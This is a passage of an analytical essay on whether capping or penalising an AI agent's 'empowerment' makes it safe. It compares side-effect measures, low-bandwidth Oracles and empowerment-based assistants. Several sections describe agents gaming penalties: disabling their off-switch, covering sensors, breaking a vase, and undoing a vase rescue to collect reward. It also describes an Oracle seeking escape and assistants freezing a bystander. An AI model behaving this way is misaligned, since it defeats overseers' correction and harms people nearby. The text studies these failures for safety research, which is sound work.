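Describing the world in more detail doesn't raise the agent's empowerment. The description could include spoiled food, cold bedrooms and stopped medical equipment, but these all depend on the same yes-or-no choice, so the total is still 1 bit. An agent with a separate switch for each home would have a million bits, but the most harm it could do is the same. If the single button works only one time in ten, the agent's empowerment falls to about 0.055 bits, yet pressing it still cuts off 100,000 homes on average.

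If control means the number of outcomes an agent can choose among, the button is a counterexample to the premise that large effects need a lot of control. If having such a button counts as having a lot of control, then empowerment doesn't measure control. The argument fails either way, because it needs "control" to mean the same thing in both premises.

The builder needs thousands of choices because he has to assemble the house piece by piece, while the agent at the button needs only one because other people have already connected a million homes to it. Computers have many controls like this button. For example, a command that deletes a database can be as short as one that displays one of its rows.

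In the other counterexample, someone nearby writes down everything the agent does. Like an agent's record of its own past actions, the notes make the agent's empowerment as high as its actions allow, even if nobody ever reads them.

The scribe is a counterexample to the premise that empowerment measures control, at least in any sense that matters for safety. It doesn't refute the conclusion, which is only about agents with little empowerment. In practice, though, a harmless agent could exceed a cap on empowerment as soon as someone kept a record of its actions, and a company that wants to supervise its agents has good reason to keep one. Error messages that vary with the mistaken command cause a similar problem, as in the retail tasks that Song and colleagues studied. The company could leave all such records out of the description, but then an agent would seem to have no influence over people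 who later act on its notes.

| What the agent can do | Empowerment | Most homes it could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one lamp | 1 bit | 0 |
| Press one button connected to a million homes | 1 bit | 1,000,000 |
| Switch three homes separately | 3 bits | 3 |
| Switch a million homes separately | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 |
| Write 1,000 characters that a scribe copies | About 6,570 bits | 0 |

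The last column roughly measures the stakes, meaning how much depends on which outcome the agent chooses. The stakes can be high or low however many outcomes there are.

### What a cap of k bits guarantees

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach within the horizon. A cap of k bits therefore limits the agent to 2ᵏ such outcomes, or 1,024 if the cap is 10 bits.

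A 10-bit cap on empowerment limits how versatile an agent can be. Suppose there are a million possible tasks, each requiring a different outcome. The agent can do at most 1,024 of them, or about one in a thousand.

A cap on empowerment limits how many outcomes an agent can choose between, but not which ones. A cap of 1 bit allows a choice between a lit and a dark room, or between leaving the power on and cutting it off for a million homes. Lowering the cap removes some outcomes, but harmful ones are no more likely to be removed first.

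An agent with low empowerment can also have large effects if they happen whatever it does. Suppose a hospital robot carries an infection and will spread it to every patient on the ward, whatever order it visits them in. If the outcome is described only by who is infected at the end of the day, the robot has zero bits of empowerment, because all its routes have the same result. The harm depends on someone's decision to send the robot onto the ward, but empowerment measures only the difference the robot's own choices make.

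If actions can fail, a cap on empowerment doesn't even limit how many outcomes an agent can bring about. Suppose an agent can aim for any of 1,024 outcomes, but nine times in ten nothing happens. Its empowerment is a tenth of 10 bits, or 1 bit, the same as if it could choose reliably between two outcomes. A cap of 1 bit would therefore still let it try for any of the 1,024.

### Weighting outcomes by how much they matter

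Channel capacity depends only on how likely each outcome is after each action. It therefore gives the button's blackout no more weight than a dark lamp, even though the blackout seems to matter more. If we label the blackout "a loss of 1,000,000" instead of "a loss of 1", the number of bits stays the same.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests, as a direction for research, minimizing only the "destructive" part of empowerment, for example the mutual information between the agent's actions and the change in value from the present state to the future one. The scribe would then score zero, since notes that nobody reads don't change the value of anything. The problem remains with the button, which would still score 1 bit because it changes the value by either nothing or an enormous loss.

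One could instead measure the stakes directly, as the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes the agent can bring about. The table did this by counting homes, but that is a poor measure of harm. A million homes losing power for a second may do less harm than one home losing it overnight when someone there depends on a ventilator. A better scale requires a judgement about what matters to people, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

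In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) consider adding weights to their measure of side effects, because people care about some states much more than others. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This may well be practical, but an overseer with good weights could check directly whether the agent can reach any very bad outcome, and would learn little more from the agent's empowerment in bits.

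### Measuring the change itself

Another response is to measure how much the agent actually changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out that the goal "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the whole internet. They would use a large number of variables to compare the world with a baseline in which nobody ever turned the AI on, and penalize the difference.

Such a measure handles both counterexamples better than empowerment does. It gives a high score to pressing the button, which changes the power supply of a million homes, and a low score to the scribe's notes, which change only some paper. It also counts the infection on the ward, because the patients would have stayed well if nobody had turned the robot on.

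However, this describes the effects of what an agent does, whereas empowerment describes what the agent could do. An agent that has reached the button but not yet pressed it may have changed almost nothing. Limiting empowerment was originally meant to keep agents out of such positions, and limiting a measure of past changes doesn't do that.

How much change one measures also depends on how one describes the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a spinning fan, which is constant in one description and always changing in another. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online reference article, warns that a crude penalty on change could work in training and fail later. An AI with a simple model of the world may expect each action to affect only a few things. With a more accurate model, it would find that every action slightly affects every particle within reach. All its actions would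 then get about the same penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence its choice.

Researchers usually take the baseline to be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because comparing the world with its starting state would count changes that other people or the weather caused. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible default. In the 2018 paper's example, a driver on a winding road who suddenly does nothing will crash. If the crash is the baseline, coffee that the driver spills in the car doesn't count as a side effect, because it would have spilled anyway.

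*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats an agent's actions as risks to be priced, applies a baseline to agents that work on computers. An action counts as a side effect if it changes a designated part of the outside world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change. Examples include payments, sent emails and database writes. Generating text doesn't count, so the definition handles the scribe example. But someone has to designate which parts of the world count, and changes to anything they leave out go unmeasured, as with a resource missing from a list of resources.

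### A vase in place of the sushi

One could compare an agent's empowerment with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A drop would indicate that the agent had destroyed options. Krakovna and colleagues considered this in 2018 and found that it would miss some side effects.

One example uses a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. If the agent had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi and the vase would have survived. The swap removes futures with an intact vase and adds futures with uneaten sushi. If it adds as many as it removes, empowerment stays the same even though the vase has broken.

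Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, called relative reachability, compares the states one by one:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N states x

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never reach x, and in between if reaching x takes time or luck. Because of the maximum with zero, the formula counts only losses.

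Suppose an agent could reach eight of ten states if it did nothing. Instead, it takes an action that puts one of the eight permanently out of reach and brings one of the other two within reach. Empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, both before and after. If we count only whether the agent can ever reach a state, and not how long it takes, relative reachability is 1/10, which reflects the loss of one state in ten.

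Even so, relative reachability doesn't measure how serious an effect is. Without added weights, every lost state counts equally. If the agent can restore the power by pressing the button again, and the state description includes only which homes have power, no state is permanently lost, so the version that ignores how long things take would give the blackout no penalty.

Alexander Turner, whose POWER measure came later, wrote in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) that impact "isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment". He proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of many goals, compared with doing nothing, and counting gains as well as losses. Making one paperclip hardly affects what else the agent could achieve, but turning the planet into paperclips uses up energy and materials that almost any other goal would need.

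By this measure, gaining access to the button can count as an impact before anyone presses it, as long as the button affects some of the goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this approach by letting other scoring functions replace the agent's estimated success at each goal. It also adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent is running, with formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

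### A rise in empowerment as a warning sign

Low empowerment might still be useful evidence of safety without guaranteeing it. A single case like the button refutes a bound, but a warning sign only has to be right often enough to be worth checking. If an overseer uses empowerment as a warning sign, the button is a danger the overseer might miss and the scribe is a false alarm, so how useful the sign is depends on how common each kind of case is.

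Rising empowerment may be a useful warning sign because an agent usually needs more options to get to the button. Suppose a robot in the lobby of a power station can reach four rooms within a minute, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment over its location. It then gets a staff card that lets it reach 64 rooms, including the control room, and its empowerment rises to 6 bits. An overseer tracking empowerment could notice this increase without knowing that staff cards are dangerous. If each room independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something dangerous, the chance that the robot could reach at least one such room would rise from 0.4% to about 6%.

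Once the robot is inside the control room, its empowerment may fall again. If the door takes more than a minute to reopen, the robot can only press the button or leave it alone, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An overseer who looked only at the current number would see its lowest value at the most dangerous moment. The overseer therefore also needs a record of the earlier rise.

There is some support for the idea that dangerous agents tend to gain options first. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures from its theorems that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources, but says its results don't prove that real superintelligent agents will seek power. The higher scores for valid logins in Song and colleagues' experiment are more direct evidence. Screening agents with their method would also be cheap, since training the estimator for the web tasks added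 only about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs.

However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. For example, the robot might not need a staff card if it could talk a technician into pressing the button.

Better evidence would come from many recorded runs in realistic test environments, including some runs that end in a dangerous action such as deleting a database or making a large unauthorized payment. Researchers could estimate the agent's empowerment at every step and check how often it rose before the dangerous action, and whether it rose early enough for someone to intervene. They would also need to know how often it rose in harmless runs. The login experiment provides neither rate. Suppose one run in a thousand is dangerous, and empowerment rises sharply in 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of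 the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs there would be 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real.

The test runs should include agents that start with dangerous access. If a company gives an agent administrator rights on its first day, the agent's empowerment doesn't have to rise before it deletes the database. Turner makes a related assumption. He thinks agents with inaccurate models of the world are unlikely to have a large impact, "assuming we don't initially put the agent near means of great impact". If most real harm comes from access that people granted at the start, a warning based on rising empowerment will miss most of it.

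Empowerment should also be compared with simpler warning signs. An alert that goes off whenever an agent enters a password would have caught every login in Song and colleagues' experiment without estimating empowerment. Empowerment would be worth using only if it revealed routes to the button that these alerts miss, such as a lockpick or a friend in the corridor.

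## Forms a limit could take and what each would bound

A company that caps an agent's empowerment has to show that the agent is under the cap, and learned estimates can't show this because they underestimate empowerment. The company can show it without an estimate by giving the agent very few actions. Other proposals replace the cap with a penalty, limit something other than empowerment, or protect people's empowerment.

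### Giving the agent fewer actions

The upper bound from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues becomes useful when an agent has few steps (n) and few actions to choose from at each step (k):

E ≤ n × log₂ k

A system that answers m yes-or-no questions has at most m bits of empowerment. The bound holds for any description of the future, so nobody has to choose sensors or noise levels. It also holds at any horizon, provided the system takes no further actions.

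The company has to count every choice the agent makes, including when it answers. If a system can answer yes or no in any one of 60 seconds, and someone can see which second it chose, it has 120 possible messages instead of two, which is 6.9 bits instead of one.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this kind of limit for an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" Oracle has to choose from a list of permitted answers that contains none of the dangerous ones. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only messages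 shorter than that.

The protection comes from which answers are permitted, not from how few bits they contain. A yes-or-no answer can still black out a million homes if someone has connected it to a switch that cuts their power. Short answers help because there are few of them, so people can check each one. Someone could read 32 permitted answers in a few minutes, whereas there are too many possible paragraphs for anyone to read.

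Answers that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If they ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, the two Oracles could each supply half of a harmful 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can check the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before asking the second. For the same reason, they require that an Oracle's reward depend only on its next answer.

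A limit on each answer also does little to limit the total. At 5 bits an answer and 100 answers a day, an Oracle can send 182,500 bits in a year, enough for nearly 28,000 characters of text.

An Oracle with a short list of possible answers can still be useful. It needs only 9 bits to say which of 500 companies' shares will do best next week. But announcing the answer may push up that company's share price, and then the Oracle is choosing the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. For questions where people can't judge an answer by itself, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the Oracle's choice and a random one, then basing the reward on how much better the Oracle's choice turned out.

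Limiting an agent's actions suits a system that picks from a menu much better than one that writes code. Most of what companies want from agents can't be reduced to a list of allowed actions. Even a short list leaves a lot of room, since an agent that chooses one of ten commands at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many for anyone to check, and can have up to 66 bits of empowerment.

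Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design doesn't limit the length of the answers but removes the Oracle's motive to give a harmful one. Occasionally, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Whenever people read the answer, the Oracle's reward is zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which rose or fell with any prediction that investors saw. Its error went to zero for answers nobody read, but not for answers people read. An Oracle like this could have thousands of bits of empowerment and no incentive to use them to escape.

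### Charging the agent for its empowerment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses subtracting empowerment from the agent's reward, so that at each step it receives

r − β × E(s)

where r is the reward for the task and β is the price of a bit. Unlike a cap, this lets the agent exceed any level of empowerment if the task pays enough.

Krakovna and colleagues explain why designers might prefer a penalty to a strict rule. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty, the robot breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth a lot, but walks around a vase because knocking it over would save only a second.

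A penalty limits empowerment only loosely. Suppose the task gives at most 10 points, the penalty is 1 point per bit of empowerment per step, and the agent could avoid all penalties by switching itself off at the start. An agent that maximizes its total reward will incur at most 10 points in penalties. This allows 1 bit for ten steps, but also 10 bits for one step, and one step may be all the agent needs to press the button. An agent that hasn't been trained well enough to maximize its reward may incur more.

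The penalty can also encourage harm. In an example from the 2016 survey, an agent destroys a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. While the vase stands, the agent can leave it or break it, and this choice can add up to 1 bit to its empowerment. If the penalty is 1 point per bit at each step, the agent could lose 100 points over 100 steps by leaving the vase intact. It can avoid nearly all of that loss by breaking the vase on the first step.

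The same incentive applies to anything the agent could use, including people. Suppose a robot in the locked room is penalized for every bit of empowerment. It would score better if nobody came when it knocked, so it would have a reason to drive away the friend in the corridor.

An agent may also be able to lower its measured empowerment without giving up any control. If the calculation uses the agent's own sensors, a robot has a reason to cover its camera. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a similar trick with ordinary rewards, in which a cleaning robot disables its vision so it won't find any messes. A company can prevent this by measuring empowerment with sensors the agent can't reach, but the agent would still have a reason to break the vase.

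In a large world, the penalty would have to use an estimated lower bound on empowerment, and an agent can lower that bound without lowering its true empowerment. An agent trained with this penalty might learn to stay in states whose empowerment the estimator underestimates.

Penalizing effective empowerment would create another loophole, because an agent that cuts off the power in all circumstances has zero effective empowerment and so receives no penalty.

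*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) rejects empowerment as a penalty because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding." This objection is only partly right. Duplicating or relabelling actions doesn't change an agent's empowerment, but merging actions or shortening the time steps does, so two companies could give the same agent very different penalties for the same behaviour.

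Penalizing empowerment makes an agent less useful, because nearly every job requires some control. An agent penalized for each bit of empowerment has a reason to turn down tools it needs and, if the penalty is large enough, to switch itself off. One possible fix is to penalize only actions that leave the agent with more empowerment than doing nothing would have. The agent then incurs no penalty for leaving a vase intact, so it has much less reason to break it.

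### Charging for changes from a baseline

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, and attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, also compare the agent's situation with a baseline. They measure what has changed instead of counting bits. Krakovna and colleagues write both in the same general form:

d = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)), summed over all x

As before, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, while wₓ is a weight. In relative reachability, x is a state and Vₓ is its reachability:

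Vₓ(s) = R(s; x) = max avg[γᴺ], taken over all policies

N is the number of steps needed to reach x. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. The function f counts only losses.

In attainable utility preservation, x is one of a set of auxiliary goals, Vₓ is the most the agent could achieve on it, and f is the absolute value, so gains count too. Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

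R(s,a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

where R(s,a) is the reward for the task, Qᵢ(s,a) is the most the agent could then expect to earn on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve anyway, and λ sets how strict it is.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and a robot could earn 4, 3 and 3 points on them if it did nothing. After it picks up a staff card and gets into a lift, it could earn 6, 3 and 2. The sizes of the changes add up to 3 points, and the original total was 10, so the penalty is 0.3λ.

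These penalties don't limit how much control an agent has. An agent that starts with every password in the company isn't penalized for keeping them, because it would still have them if it did nothing. The penalties do discourage it from breaking a vase, whereas a penalty on empowerment could reward it for doing so.

The choice of baseline can change the agent's behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, when the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt to avoid being penalised when the customer ate it. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes this incentive, but the agent may then undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so several versions of the agent were penalised for as long as it stayed intact.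 They collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Both teams solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised only once for each change. Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grids, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five grids, although none of the goals described a side effect. Even five random goals were enough to produce the careful behaviour.

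Relative reachability failed in two of the grids. In one, the agent would shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. The agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, since staying on didn't reduce what it could reach. With attainable utility preservation, staying on counted as a large gain in ability, so the agent didn't disable it.

Penalizing gains can stop an agent from making changes people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. The penalty for this was λ, which was larger than the reward of 1.

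The penalty can also be very small if the agent could make the same gain a moment later. Suppose it can disable its off-switch either now or at the next step. Doing nothing now still leaves it time to disable the switch, so the two choices look almost the same. In such an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. It would be 250, at their usual discount, if disabling the switch were compared with shutting down. Their full method avoids the problem by looking at what would follow if the agent did nothing for several steps, by which time it would have shut down.

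Comparing an action with waiting does little to penalize an agent for taking opportunities that last. If a staff card stays on the table, the agent could still take it after nine idle steps. Taking it now lets the agent use it only a few steps sooner, so the penalty stays small. A company that wants to stop agents from gathering resources can't rely on this comparison, because many resources will still be there later.

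The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* guarantees that bad outcomes are rare, which neither penalty does by itself, but it requires someone to recognize those outcomes when they happen. A low rate may also be good enough for broken vases but not for blackouts, since one blackout could do more harm than thousands of broken vases.

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which would mean about 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs for the 64 million possible inventories in Craftax. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and operate equipment, then using these skills as auxiliary goals when it gets a more ambitious job. This is more practical, but the agent could freely change anything that none of those goals depended on.

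### Limiting how far people follow advice

For an AI that can only give advice, Oberman analyzes a cap on the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The cap has to come from outside the conversation so that nothing the AI writes can raise it. For example, a hospital could have its doctors decide a fixed share of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Such a cap limits how far an adviser can reduce what the person can secure for herself. Oberman takes the total value, by the person's own standards, that she could be sure of getting whatever the adviser wrote, and compares it with what she could get with no adviser. The largest possible loss is proportional to the cap and grows with how far ahead one looks. With a cap of 5% and an effective horizon of ten steps, she could lose up to half of the total value. At twenty steps or more, the bound no longer guarantees her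 anything.

The cap doesn't bound the value already lost to steering. Suppose a woman follows an adviser only one time in a hundred, but doing so even once would make her lose her house permanently. The chance that she still has the house is 37% after 100 decisions and less than 1% after 500. The cap holds throughout, but once she has lost the house, it limits only further losses from her new position.

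Oberman also proves a bound on the loss as counted from the first day, if she otherwise follows her own best plan. The bound is consistent with the example because losses far in the future count for little on the first day, even though they count fully once they have happened.

Capping how often a person follows advice also limits the adviser's empowerment. If the adviser could steer the woman to any of 1,024 options (10 bits) each time she obeyed, a 1% cap would leave it at most 0.1 bits per decision. That was still enough for her to lose the house, because the adviser had many chances and needed to succeed only once.

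To enforce the cap, a company would need to know what people would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe directly. The cap also blocks good advice as much as bad, so a doctor who is allowed to follow an accurate AI in only 5% of cases loses most of the benefit. Oberman adds that the people who enforce the cap may use AI themselves, and that the guarantee covers one person's relationship with an adviser, not a whole society.

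### Protecting people's empowerment instead

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, take the opposite approach: robots should maintain people's empowerment. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots to avoid harming people, obey orders and protect themselves. Salge and Polani argue that today's robots can't apply such laws because words like "harm" are ambiguous, and even lawyers disagree about what they cover. They propose that a robot instead use three measurable quantities. It would maintain a person's empowerment to protect her and its own empowerment to protect itself, and it would use the influence of her actions on it to stay responsive to her.

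The proposal is meant as a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behaviour. It also gives a robot a reason to act when stopping would be dangerous. A kill switch is a crude safeguard if someone presses it while the robot is doing something vital.

This approach does not limit the machine's own empowerment. A robot that has to keep doors open for people may need a lot of control over the doors. But the approach handles the blackout better than a cap on the machine's empowerment does. Cutting the power to a million homes takes away people's control over their lamps, so if one person in each home loses 1 bit, the total loss is a million bits.

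In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method by adding a weighted estimate of a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In one of their examples, a robot can open four doors for a person but doesn't know where she wants to go. One door is too small for her, and two lead to the same place, so the robot can give her the most empowerment by opening just two doors, without guessing her destination.

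They tested the method on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. They compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
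|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all possible cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the real goal, because the person then waited beside it and gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took nearly twice as long with it as with the best goal-inferring assistant. When the person started in a corner, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time, so its disadvantage was much smaller.

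Calculating empowerment was too slow for tests with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the places the system could end up, which is quick to compute but isn't measured in bits. They used it to train an assistant for people landing a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant raises a person's effective empowerment instead. The method learns which future states tend to follow from her actions and needs no model of her goals. Agents trained this way helped simulated people in a grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a game where two players cook together. Neither form of empowerment gives the assistant a reason to consider anyone except the person it is helping.

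### Harm to a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant that helps one person affects others nearby. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The simulated user and bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, scored a point on reaching it, and then got a new goal elsewhere. The team trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither assistant received a reward or penalty for its effects on the bystander.

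The team measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and added it up over the episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Disempowered when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
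|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximizing assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

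The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

Goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user was nearby. The researchers think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already allowed for those movements by modeling them as random, so the assistant had less reason to stop them.

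Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this kind of harm occurs. Suppose an assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the random assistant does. The bystander is disempowered if their total loss from these extra choices exceeds any gains from everything else the assistant does differently. This condition is close to the definition of disempowerment, so the theorem doesn't help much in predicting which assistants will cause harm.

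Under the study's definition, any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might do worse than a random one in about half the layouts by chance. Most of the disempowerment rates for the empowerment-maximizing assistant are near or below that level. They show that helping one person doesn't guarantee protecting another, but not that the assistant usually did serious harm. Chance can't explain the 96% rate for the goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander.

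The estimate of empowerment was also rough. The team varied the bystander's first move and then had everyone, including the assistant, move at random. The estimate therefore measured how much room the assistant's past actions had left the bystander, and largely missed whether the assistant would block the bystander's next move.

In a further experiment, the team trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 new layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter the goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward than with the user-only assistant, and the user earned less.

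The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is no obvious right answer about whom to favour. A sum can also rise when one person gains a lot at another's expense. For example, 6 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander give a higher sum than 3 bits for each. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power when they combine their measures of individual power, so their method would favour the equal split.

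With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know which actions each of them can take. Yang and colleagues think this may be unrealistic even for people in the same room, and an agent on the web can affect people it never encounters.
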